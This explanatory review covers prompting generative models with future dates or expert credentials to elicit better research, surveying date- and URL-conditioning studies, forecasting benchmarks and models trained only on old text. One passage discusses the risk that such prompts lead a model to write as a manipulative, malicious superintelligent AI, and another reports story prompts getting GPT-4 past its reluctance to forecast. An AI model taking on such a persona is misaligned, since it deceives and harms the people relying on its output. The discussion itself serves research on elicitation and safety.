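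Together, the two positions suggest asking whether some special cause explains the described events better than chance does. Chance can explain twenty days of mixed weather, but a sudden, complete and verified solution to a problem nobody had been able to solve calls for a special cause, and the model may attribute it to error, fraud or an AI.

Despite his doubts, johnswentworth thought that if a system with at least human-level general intelligence arrived the next month and nobody could delay its release, its user should certainly prompt it for future alignment research. He advised starting with dates in the near future and reading the output before going further.

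### The computing budget

Another reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* doubted that any model could do what the year-4000 prompt asks. Either the model works through two thousand years of history in detail, which would take far more computation than anyone would use to answer a prompt, or it skips over them, in which case the result will diverge from what would really have happened. The reader suspected that a capable model wouldn't simulate anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

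Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely. The model only has to predict observations as if they came from a simulation. It might represent human thinking in detail, along with basic facts about the physical world, such as that human bodies are fragile, without tracking individual cells. He also thought it plausible that models with enormous computing resources would exist before AI became a serious threat. Answering a similar doubt about his follow-up, he argued that the computation needed should grow at most in proportion to the length of time simulated, and more slowly if the model finds shortcuts.

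This reply works for the physical world. A model can predict what a textbook contains without predicting the weather in the year 3100 or nearly anything else that happens. It can't leave out the thinking, because the book reports the results of that thinking. Suppose 10,000 researchers work for the whole 2,000 years, which makes 20 million years of work, and the book is 300,000 tokens long. Each token then represents about 67 years of research, and the model normally computes a token in one pass through its layers. The model could write notes first, which would add many more passes, and it might avoid the dead ends that take up a lot of researchers' time. But finding a quicker route to the same discoveries would itself be original research, and the prompt doesn't provide that route.

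The objection concerns ability, so better wording can't answer it, any more than endorsements under a heading could supply the steps of a proof.

### Asking the model directly

The same reader then considered that the long prompt might only be meant to prime the model's imagination, with no simulation of the intervening centuries. In that case, the reader didn't see how it was any safer than asking the model directly to write an alignment textbook with proofs, or why anyone would need to go through Alice if the model is such a good scientist.

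The reply was that Jermyn's model just predicts the next observation or token, so nobody can count on it to give a true answer to a question. This is right for a base model. The objection and the reply both concern elicitation, since they assume that the model could write the book.

The reply is weaker for a post-trained model, since post-training already does much of what Alice's 132 theorems were meant to do. Her credentials might still help if the model writes like a typical expert after post-training when it could do better, but they might also hurt by making an ordinary request look like the opening of a story. In mathematics, a user can test this by prompting with and without the credentials and running the proofs through the same checker.

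## GPT-3.5 asked for a full solution and for articles dated after its training

In January 2023, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues described a few small trials of prompts like Jermyn's on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model much weaker than today's. The trials are mostly of historical interest, but the accompanying explanation applies to any text predictor whose prompt has an improbable heading or date.

### One title, with and without a publisher

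The first prompt was only a heading, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". At a temperature of zero, text-davinci-003, which had been post-trained with human ratings, first wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, then recommended defining the system's goals and developing an ethical framework. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was a reasonable prediction because an article written under that title at the time would most likely only discuss what a solution might involve.

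They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. The model wrote an introduction to a report that "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem," including principles and strategies for building beneficial AI, but the introduction didn't name any of them. The three extra words changed the kind of document the model predicted, from an essay on the difficulty of the problem to a report claiming success, but did not visibly add any knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues also cautioned that they had elicited an article claiming to solve alignment and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

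The base model, davinci, was harder to prompt, and at zero temperature it tended to repeat itself or recite memorised passages. It continued the plain title with the remark that a full solution "would require a lot of work", and adding the ARC label did not seem to help. The label did work on the post-trained model, which is a less pure text predictor, so it is hard to attribute the effect to prediction alone. Hubinger and colleagues printed their first attempt at each prompt, which rules out cherry-picking but doesn't show how often a label works.

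An earlier version of the paper used a future date instead of the ARC label. The paper's writers removed that example after further trials convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real".

### Newspaper articles from 2050 and 2100

In those further trials, Hubinger and colleagues gave a slightly older model, text-davinci-002, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked it whether they were authentic. The model often, though not always, labeled an article inauthentic when its date was later than 2022, even if it had labeled the same article authentic with an earlier date and nothing in the text pointed to a particular year. The effect did not grow steadily with the date, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

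GPT-3.5 also missed clues that a careful reader would notice. It accepted reports of Democratic midterm gains in odd-numbered years, when the United States holds no midterms, and of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and indirect, and gave no counts. They "weakly" believed that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

A model whose data ends in the early 2020s is right to reject a newspaper dated 2050, because any such page in its data must be fiction, a forecast or a mistake. But a model that had learned where its data ends should reject one dated 2100 just as firmly. GPT-3.5's answers may have depended on something cruder, such as which years tend to appear in which kinds of text.

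The test also requires the model to give a verdict, whereas a superior-author prompt requires it to continue a text. For continuations, Hubinger and colleagues had only an informal observation that GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone living now, even when explicitly told not to. For example, it used "today" for the actual present instead of the date in the prompt.

### A camera that stopped recording

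Comparing training data to a camera's output suggests why a date in the prompt might not have the effect a user wants. The model also learns how its camera works, including which websites people copied, what they filtered out and when they stopped collecting. A model that predicts real camera footage always goes from earlier frames to later ones. A language model's documents come in no particular date order, so it has to infer the time of writing from the text, along with other hidden facts.

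Suppose a user enters a heading dated 2050. The heading could come from a collection that continues until 2050, in which case the model should extrapolate and write what somebody would write then. Or somebody in the present could have typed that date, in which case the model should write what people now put under such headings. Hubinger and colleagues call the second case predicting a counterfactual present. Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly did this, though they saw no way to get direct evidence without good tools for examining a model's internal workings.

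Some invented numbers show how the two explanations compete. Say the model gives 1 chance in 1,000 that its collection continues to 2050, and 1 in 100 documents in such a collection would have that date. In a collection that ended in 2022, 1 document in 10,000 has it, thanks to novelists, forecasters and typing errors. The weights are then

- real future: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- counterfactual present: 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

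The real future gets about 9% of the total and the counterfactual present about 91%.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is the least certain of these. Hubinger and colleagues think a model could reasonably put it above zero, since its training documents come from many different dates and developers sometimes pre-train a model on one year's data, then train it further on the next year's. But if the model has learned that its training data ends at a fixed time, the figure is zero, and no wording of the date will make it predict a document from the future.

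If a prompt describes a counterfactual present but asks for better work than people could plausibly write now, the model has to account for the difference somehow. It might infer that alignment research in this imagined present is further along than in the real one. Hubinger and colleagues mention this as a reassuring possibility, since it would limit how strange the predictions could get. The other possibilities they discuss are less helpful to the user.

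### Stories, prompts and AI authors

Fiction is the obvious one. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to be a very likely result when a user asks for a forum post from 2030 and the model looks for one that somebody could have written today. (Exaggerated claims about an author's ability may have the same effect.)

The model may also treat its input as a prompt rather than as the document it describes. People publish their prompts along with the replies, so the training data contains many of both. If the input describes something improbable enough, it is more likely that someone wrote it to get a prediction out of a model than that the thing happened. A text predictor might then add more instructions, because an unfinished prompt is usually followed by the rest of the prompt.

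Very high quality can also suggest that an AI produced the work. Hubinger and colleagues observe that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players, while a sufficiently strong game in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve in other fields, a prompt that asks for outstanding work in those fields will increasingly lead the model to predict an AI author.

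Hubinger and colleagues gave a small demonstration of this inference using text-davinci-002, which wrote a bland article headed "The future of AI". When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model completed it with "an AI writer". When they put the same words straight after the heading, it completed them with "Sophia", which could be a person or the well-known humanoid robot. The model may have taken its own prose as evidence of a machine author, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that post-training might have made it inclined to call itself an AI. They also got different outputs when they repeated their trials later, even at zero temperature.

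Their main concern here is that the model may write as a manipulative AI, which is also the concern behind Jermyn's imagined ban on machine learning. They argue that the chance of this can't be reduced below a certain level. If the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malicious superintelligent AI already exists and could stage any evidence the prompt mentions, then that AI is a ten times likelier explanation for the evidence than a human breakthrough with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The model could be dangerous without being superintelligent itself, because a person of ordinary ability can also do harm by imitating someone malicious.

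The AI-author inference causes a different problem for someone who only wants good research. If praise for the author makes the model predict an AI instead of a more capable person, the quality of the answer depends on what the training data suggests AI writing is like. In 2022, much AI writing resembled the bland article.

### The proposed remedies

To guard against fiction, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that would rarely be true of a hoax. For example, the alignment textbook could be online on several days but not on 1 April. Other researchers could publish detailed technical analyses of it, and well-known people could cryptographically sign testimonials, which would make them very hard to forge. Like Jermyn's observations, these are much less effective in an ordinary text prompt, because a novelist could write the same claims.

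Hiding the fact that a prompt is a prompt looks harder. A developer could train another model to spot artificial prompts and keep only those it doesn't flag, but some things are easier to check than to fake. For instance, nobody knows the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, so a user can't supply them, and a model can easily check any that the user invents. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that concealment would succeed. They have more hope for a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the described situation were real. AI companies have a commercial reason to want such a model, since a chatbot that answered each question by writing a longer question would be useless.

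To get a model to interpret future dates literally, developers could train it on documents in chronological order, as in Jermyn's follow-up. Each new document would then come only shortly after the last one the model saw, so a request about next month would resemble its training tasks, but a request about 2050 would not.

The more practical proposal is for developers to label each training document with its true date and web address, in a marked format. Hubinger and colleagues pass on a suggestion to insert these labels at random points in the text, so that users could also ask the model to guess the date and address of any passage. They want developers to commit publicly to never training on false labels. Invented labels in users' prompts could still work, because the model would have learned only from true ones.

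In the invented example, the counterfactual present was more likely than the real future because 1 in 10,000 ordinary documents carried the date 2050. If labels were reliable enough that only 1 in 10 million ordinary documents carried that date, the weight of the counterfactual present would fall from 0.0001 to 0.0000001, and the probability of the real future would rise to about 99%. The gain still depends on the model assigning some initial probability to the longer collection.

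The last suggestion is to ask for less. A user could list conditions from most to least probable, measure the quality of the work at each step, and stop when it no longer improves. Going further adds risk and gains nothing if the model can't do better.

### Models trained with dates

A model with date labels already existed when Hubinger and colleagues wrote. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) further trained T5, a Google language model, to fill in names and dates hidden in sentences from news articles. They used a million articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version with a label such as "year: 2014" before each sentence, and another on the same articles without labels.

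They then tested both models on articles from 2019 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the right answer, the labelled model scored 29.5 and the unlabelled one 27.8. On a separate set of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for, they scored 22.2 and 19.8 for those years. None of the models could predict the facts that changed after training, and the label only helped the model keep giving the right answer for facts that had stayed the same.

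Dhingra and colleagues tested the model's uncertainty further into the future. They wrote 86 questions about where something would be in a given year. Some answers never change, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle, and others change every year, such as the location of basketball's All-Star Game. As the years passed, the labelled model became less certain about the changeable answers. It stayed about equally certain about the stable ones until 2022, after which its uncertainty grew even about landmarks. The researchers did not check whether the model's answers were right, and they warn that 86 questions of their own choosing may be a biased sample.

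This evidence suggests that a date label can get sensible extrapolation from a model for about four years. The model mostly predicts that things will stay the same, with growing uncertainty about things that usually change, but a user hoping for the research of 2050 wants to know what will be different.

*TiMoE* (2025) combines several models trained on text from different periods and switches off those trained on text later than the date the user gives. On questions whose answers vary with time, it did about 3% better than models of similar size that received the date only in words. This could help with the problem Jermyn foresaw with alternative histories, where later knowledge leaks into earlier years. It can't help with dates after the last period, because none of its models covers them.

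### Models trained with addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the other half of the labelling proposal. They put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

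The addresses also let users steer the finished model. On a set of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7 with no address. It scored 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model was the same in each case, so the 7.3-point gap between the two sites shows that the supposed source affected how much of its ability the model showed on this test.

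The web address doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable one for each of their tests, including one for a fact-quiz site, without trying out alternatives. These addresses raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but barely affected a model trained without labels, which went from 55.7 to 55.8. This result comes closest to what a superior-author prompt tries to do, since a made-up source that the model had never seen improved its answers. The improvement is small, though, and many existing sources answer the questions correctly. The name of a quiz site prompts the model to be accurate about common knowledge, and there are thousands of real examples of that, but no real address marks the work of authors better than all the others in the data.

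When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model scored as well on average as it did with real addresses. They conclude that addresses help training mainly by showing which documents belong together. But a user couldn't invent a meaningful new address from random strings, so steering the model with a new address presumably does require meaningful names. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not test dates. They also left the labels out of the training loss, so their models never learned to guess a passage's source, which was one of the uses Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

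Full web addresses also helped in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), where a model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference to the speed of learning. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found topic labels nearly as good as addresses. Neither result settles how well a quality label would steer a finished model.

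Training with labels can also weaken the inference that ordinary prompts rely on. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known rules and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden context from short passages. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained entirely with addresses, which scored 50.3 on average without them, against 55.7 for an ordinary model. A model that always gets the source from a label has less need to infer it from the text during training. A prompt made of a heading and a few endorsements is also very short, so it gives the model little text to infer from.

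### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Newer models have also had trouble with dates after their training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model denied that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and that it had no web access at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologised once it could search the web.

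Summaries of the model's reasoning show how it interpreted such material. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the summary, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) covers another user's ordinary questions in February 2026. In those summaries, real news reports were described as "alternate reality or satire", a counterfactual scenario and a test of the model. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered that the year might be "a prompt for predictions or a fictional setting".

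These resemble the misreadings that Hubinger and colleagues listed three years earlier. They are reasonable inferences from the data, because a collection that ends in 2024 contains little about late 2025 except forecasts and stories. But the evidence is anecdotal. It comes from one model, users reported it because it was odd, and nobody compared the same questions under earlier dates. Gemini 3 was also post-trained, and its training to resist trickery may have contributed.

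Treating the situation as fiction did less harm than one might expect. The user in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it spent a lot of time and text on its doubts first. A post-trained model can treat a situation as hypothetical and still work seriously on the task, but a base model that takes a heading for the start of a story will continue the story.

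### The missing test

Hubinger and colleagues end with a list of open questions, including whether base models given a future date try to predict the future or just write fiction about it. I know of no published controlled test of this. *TIME* (2026) reviews research on time in language models, including work on dated facts, the order of events and the decline in performance on text later than the training data. These subjects are related to the question but different from it.

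A fairly simple direct test would be to take real articles published after a base model's data ends and measure the model's prediction penalty on them under the true date, an earlier date and no date. If the model treats later dates as a sign of fiction, the true date should make real news harder to predict. Dhingra and colleagues came close to this test. On the 2019–20 articles, their date-labelled model had a perplexity, a measure that rises with the average penalty, of 13.58, against 14.37 for the unlabelled one, so the later dates did not make prediction worse. But these were two separately trained models, and the extra training with labels used only news, so a future date was unlikely to suggest a novel to the labelled model, though it could to one trained on the whole web.

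Hubinger and colleagues propose another experiment that would show whether a model fails because it treats the prompt as fiction or because it lacks the ability. They would take an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook, change the number of spatial dimensions from three to seven, and have the model continue the text. The model might write science fiction, ignore the change and return to the original text, or work out the correct physics for seven dimensions. A physicist could tell which it had done, because the equations for seven dimensions can be derived even though they aren't in the textbook.

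## Models asked about discoveries made after their training data

Researchers can't check a model's version of a 2050 textbook until 2050, but they can ask a model whose training data ends in 2021 about discoveries made in 2022 and compare its answers with what happened. These tests need care because later facts may have got into the training data, and because the question writers know the answers and may give part of them away.

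### Stories set in 2022

In mid-2023, the Baylor University economists Pham and Cunningham compared two ways of asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022 (*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, 2024). At the time, OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of both models' training data. For each Oscar, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the 2022 ceremony, ending as the presenter announces the winner. Two assistants with separate accounts each entered every prompt 50 times, which gave 100 answers per prompt.

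| Award and real winner | GPT-4 right, direct prompt | GPT-4 right, story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Random guessing would score 20% in the acting categories and 10% for Best Picture.

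Much of the gain from the stories came from getting the models to answer. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to choose in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26%. It named one person in only 26 trials, and chose Will Smith in 19 of them (73%). GPT-3.5 named one person in 17 direct trials and chose Smith every time. It named him in 80 out of 100 stories, so the stories produced more answers but slightly less accurate ones. This explains the Best Actress result less well. GPT-4 chose Chastain in 13 of the roughly 59 direct trials where it named one person (22%), against 42% in the stories.

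Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had made its models less likely to make predictions, since its usage rules cover matters such as financial advice and gambling. They showed the same effect with a medical question. GPT-4 did not suggest causes when asked directly about a headache and blood in the urine, but when they asked for a scene about these symptoms in the style of Tennessee Williams, it wrote one in which a doctor mentions kidney stones, infection and cancer. They also speculated that storytelling itself might help, but could not separate the two explanations because they had tested only OpenAI's models.

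The answers might also have been in the data. The study checked this with questions that no earlier text could have answered, such as the winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in the 2022 college basketball tournament. Both models failed under both prompts, so they probably weren't recalling answers from their data. A few later facts could still have entered during post-training, and the 2022 Oscars were much more widely discussed than a lottery draw. A perfect score for Kotsur looks more like recall than a forecast made six months ahead. But post-trained models often repeat the same answer, so 100 trials provide much less evidence than 100 independent forecasts. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's stories favoured the right person for four awards out of five.

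Both models refused every direct request for monthly inflation and unemployment figures, but the stories included them, with accuracy that varied by speaker. When an unnamed economist read out the rates in a lecture to undergraduates, they were mostly wrong. When Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, read them out in a speech, GPT-4's unemployment figures followed the real decline, and the range of its answers included the true rate in every month. Its inflation figures were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation.

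The Powell prompt is the closest the experiment comes to testing a superior author, and it did do better than the lecture prompt. However, it also set the speech in October 2022, while the lecture had no date, so the choice of speaker may not explain the improvement. Powell's inflation figures were also very spread out. For October 2021, a month after the training data ended, the middle 90% ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, and the model was no more accurate one month ahead than eleven. When the prompt added that Russia had invaded Ukraine and that the West was leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas, GPT-4's typical inflation figure fell and moved further from the truth, although an embargo would normally raise prices. The model seems to have continued a steady trend and repeated common expectations, which worked for unemployment that year but not for inflation.

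### Choosing the real result of a study

Researchers can also test a model without asking it to write anything. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". They ran the model on both versions and counted the one with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, as its choice. This tests Yudkowsky's claim that learning to predict papers rewards knowing how experiments turn out.

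On 200 such pairs, the models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% for self-reported expertise on the topic raised the human score to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than their chat versions, which suggests that post-training for conversation hid or damaged some of the ability.

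Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had memorised the papers. They compared how well each model predicted a passage with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since a memorised passage is easy for the model to predict but hard to compress. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorisation and the test abstracts did not. This check is fairly weak, because papers known to be in some models' training data gave similar results to papers known to be absent. Two other findings are more convincing. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience literature without the test papers still beat the human experts.

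An abstract may also contain clues to its own result, because researchers write the opening after they know how the study came out and may introduce the problem in a way that hints at the answer. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods as well. Luo and colleagues took this to mean that the models had learned how methods relate to findings in neuroscience, but the models may have been using these clues. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at this test, so choosing the right abstract doesn't seem to require following an argument in its normal order.

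Later tests used purpose-written descriptions instead of abstracts. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had experts write 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. They used only papers published after March 2025, which they assumed was later than the models' training data, and turned off web search. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest asked for a written or numerical answer. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 81.4% on abstract pairs, because random guessing would get half of the pairs right but almost none of the numerical questions.

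The experts could tell which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a question unanswerable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought the outcome highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, whatever confidence they reported. In the neuroscience test, by contrast, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. However, Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between the two perplexities instead of asking the models how confident they were. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a model's probabilities may contain information that its statements about itself lack.

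Background notes that experts prepared for each question raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The full notes usually helped more than notes without the facts the models already knew, so part of the gain came from reminding the models of those facts. When the models wrote their own notes first, their accuracy usually fell. This looks like a small latent ability that a well-informed prompt can bring out, but the experts had read the paper before choosing the notes, so their choice of facts may have pointed towards the result.

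*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used the strictest control on leakage. It collected 79 benchmark results from 52 newly released AI papers and had models predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 with web search was off by 14.1 on average, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the real scores. A model can thus predict a good deal about results that are new to it, at least when they are familiar kinds of measurements.

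### Recognising an idea and producing one

For the simplest results, choosing the right result and producing it are nearly the same task. If an abstract has reached the words "blocking this receptor", and memory can only improve or get worse, a model that assigns the right outcome a higher probability will also write it more often. The difference appears when there are many possible answers, as with a new method, theory or proof.

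If a model prefers the true idea to any single wrong one 81% of the time, then among 999 wrong ideas that are equally hard to reject, about 190 will rank above the true one on average. Ruling out about four-fifths of the list is useful, but it is far from identifying the true idea. The calculation also assumes that somebody has already put the true idea on the list, as in a multiple-choice test, whereas a researcher has to think of it.

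Two studies tested models with both multiple-choice and open questions on the same material. Sehwag and colleagues turned their multiple-choice questions into open ones about the same experiments, and accuracy fell in nearly every model family. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built several kinds of question from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. On advances after its training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the approach that had worked, out of four options, 79.2% of the time (chance is 25%). When it had to propose an approach itself, an automated judge gave its proposals an average of 5.04 out of 10, and 3.3 for how closely they matched what researchers had done.

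One of their examples concerns opioid painkillers, which can stop people breathing. A December 2025 study made progress on this problem using compounds that make the opioid receptor favour releasing a small molecule, GTP, over binding it. GPT-5.4 had this approach among its four options but chose drugs that activate the receptor more weakly. When asked for the date of the result, it answered November 2029.

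A proposal that differs from the published one could still work, so a low match doesn't prove that it is bad. The judge scored the various models' proposals between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, scores rose from 2.9 to 6.2 for specificity and from 2.4 to 4.9 for novelty, but only from 2.2 to 3.3 for match with the real advance. This trend is relevant to worries about imitation, because newer models' proposals had much more of the detail and originality that people expect of research but came only a little closer to what succeeded.

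The same models all scored close to 50%, no better than chance, when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Wu and colleagues also compared advances from before and after each model's training data ended and found only modest differences. GPT-5.4's score on the multiple-choice questions was less than four points higher for the earlier advances, so memory of the published papers explains little of that score.

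*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write the title and abstract of a real AI paper that had not yet appeared, a task closer to a superior-author prompt. The models received the titles and abstracts of the few earlier papers that the new one relied on most. An automated judge scored how similar the result was to the real abstract, from 1 to 10. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, and submitting one of the earlier papers scored 4.31. GPT-5 scored 5.64, or 5.86 when it could also search the earlier literature.

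Some individual answers were much better than that. In one case, the earlier papers dealt with unanswerable questions and with how language models represent truth and falsehood internally. The real paper found a direction in a model's internal activity that marks a question as unanswerable. GPT-5 with search proposed nearly the same thing and scored 9. This is impressive, but whoever chose the earlier papers already had the idea of combining them, so the prompt supplied some of the hard part.

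Ajith and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5 the number of citations gained in the following twelve months, which resembles a prompt that describes how well the work was received. The average score fell to 5.37. The judge measured similarity, not quality, so the result is little evidence of whether the papers got better, but information about success didn't help the model find the idea.

They then had models simulate a whole year of AI research day by day, adding each invented paper to the literature that later ones could build on. Jermyn had suggested simulating the AI Alignment Forum in a similar way over five years. The invented papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period, and they became less novel as the year went on, mostly because they increasingly resembled earlier invented papers. Simulating further into the future this way would probably add less and less.

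If models are better at choosing ideas than producing them, they could produce many ideas and then choose among them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models on 11,488 pairs of research ideas, labelled by which had done better on a public benchmark. With this training, models with only 8 billion parameters outperformed much larger models without it. Choosing among ideas helps only if at least one of them is good.

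### Models trained only on old text

The most famous ideas make poor test questions for a modern model because its training data covers them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how hard it is to hide them. In one experiment, a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two accounts was a genuine reinterpretation of the evidence, in cases that included relativity against Lorentz's older theory of the aether. The model was right 87% of the time when the prompts used the real names, and 48% of the time, no better than chance, when they replaced every name with a neutral symbol. It still got relativity right every time, because the theory's formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

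Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test", reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could find something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, and thought the systems of the time were still far from that kind of creativity.

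The test is attractive because the pieces of general relativity existed by 1911 and the answer is easy to check. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and began to connect gravity with acceleration in 1907, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The right equations give the size of this extra shift, so an examiner could check a model's equations against it without relying on how persuasive the writing is.

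Researchers have begun to build models that could take such a test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, the largest of its kind that they knew of. They first measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. The descriptions were more surprising for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the increase levelled off. This shows that the model is less familiar with later events. Testing whether it can predict events would require comparing real ones with invented alternatives, as in the neuroscience test.

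They also gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years later, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, these models solved far fewer than similar models trained on the modern web, though the number rose slowly with model size. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required recognizing that decoding reverses encoding, but the prompt supplied everything else.

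Levine and colleagues have so far only proposed tests for discoveries. They suggest seeing whether a model could arrive at Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography. The base model is publicly available, according to the page for talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, so a user could also try a superior-author prompt on it. For example, the user could give it a heading with Turing's title and the year 1936, which is after its training data ends, and compare the resulting paper with the real one.

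It is difficult to keep later facts out of old text. An earlier version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Leaks can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. A single modern preface to a physics book could spoil the Einstein Test. Post-training can also introduce later facts, since Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to rate talkie's answers and to write practice conversations with it.

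*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose 1913 cutoff is two years later than the one Hassabis proposed. Its developers built the assistant's training answers from historical text so that post-training wouldn't leak later knowledge into the model. On a test of school science questions, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. But even the largest historical models correctly recalled only a modest share of events from before their cutoffs. A model that can't reliably recall what people knew in 1911 is unlikely to make new discoveries.

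Such a model may write a fluent answer even when it has no basis for one. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of rules for ritual jade. The grammar was flawless, but the answers were completely wrong. Critics expect the same failure from a model prompted to write a textbook dated 2050. Readers can easily spot the errors here only because they already know what the internet and Bitcoin are.

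A failure on the Einstein Test would be hard to interpret for now, because models trained only on old text are weak for reasons unrelated to invention. There is less old text than modern text, and scanning errors make it much less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If a model that capable passed the test, it would be strong evidence that a predictor can go beyond its authors, provided that no later physics had leaked into the training data, but a failure wouldn't show what a much stronger model could do.

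## Characters with an IQ of 9000 and expert personas

A user who wants better work than a model gives by default can describe a better author in the prompt instead of changing the date. Jermyn's prompt established Alice's standing with 132 theorems, but most people who try this just tell the model that it is brilliant. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo makes an argument about when such praise should work. Several groups have since measured the effect of more modest praise.

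### When praise should help

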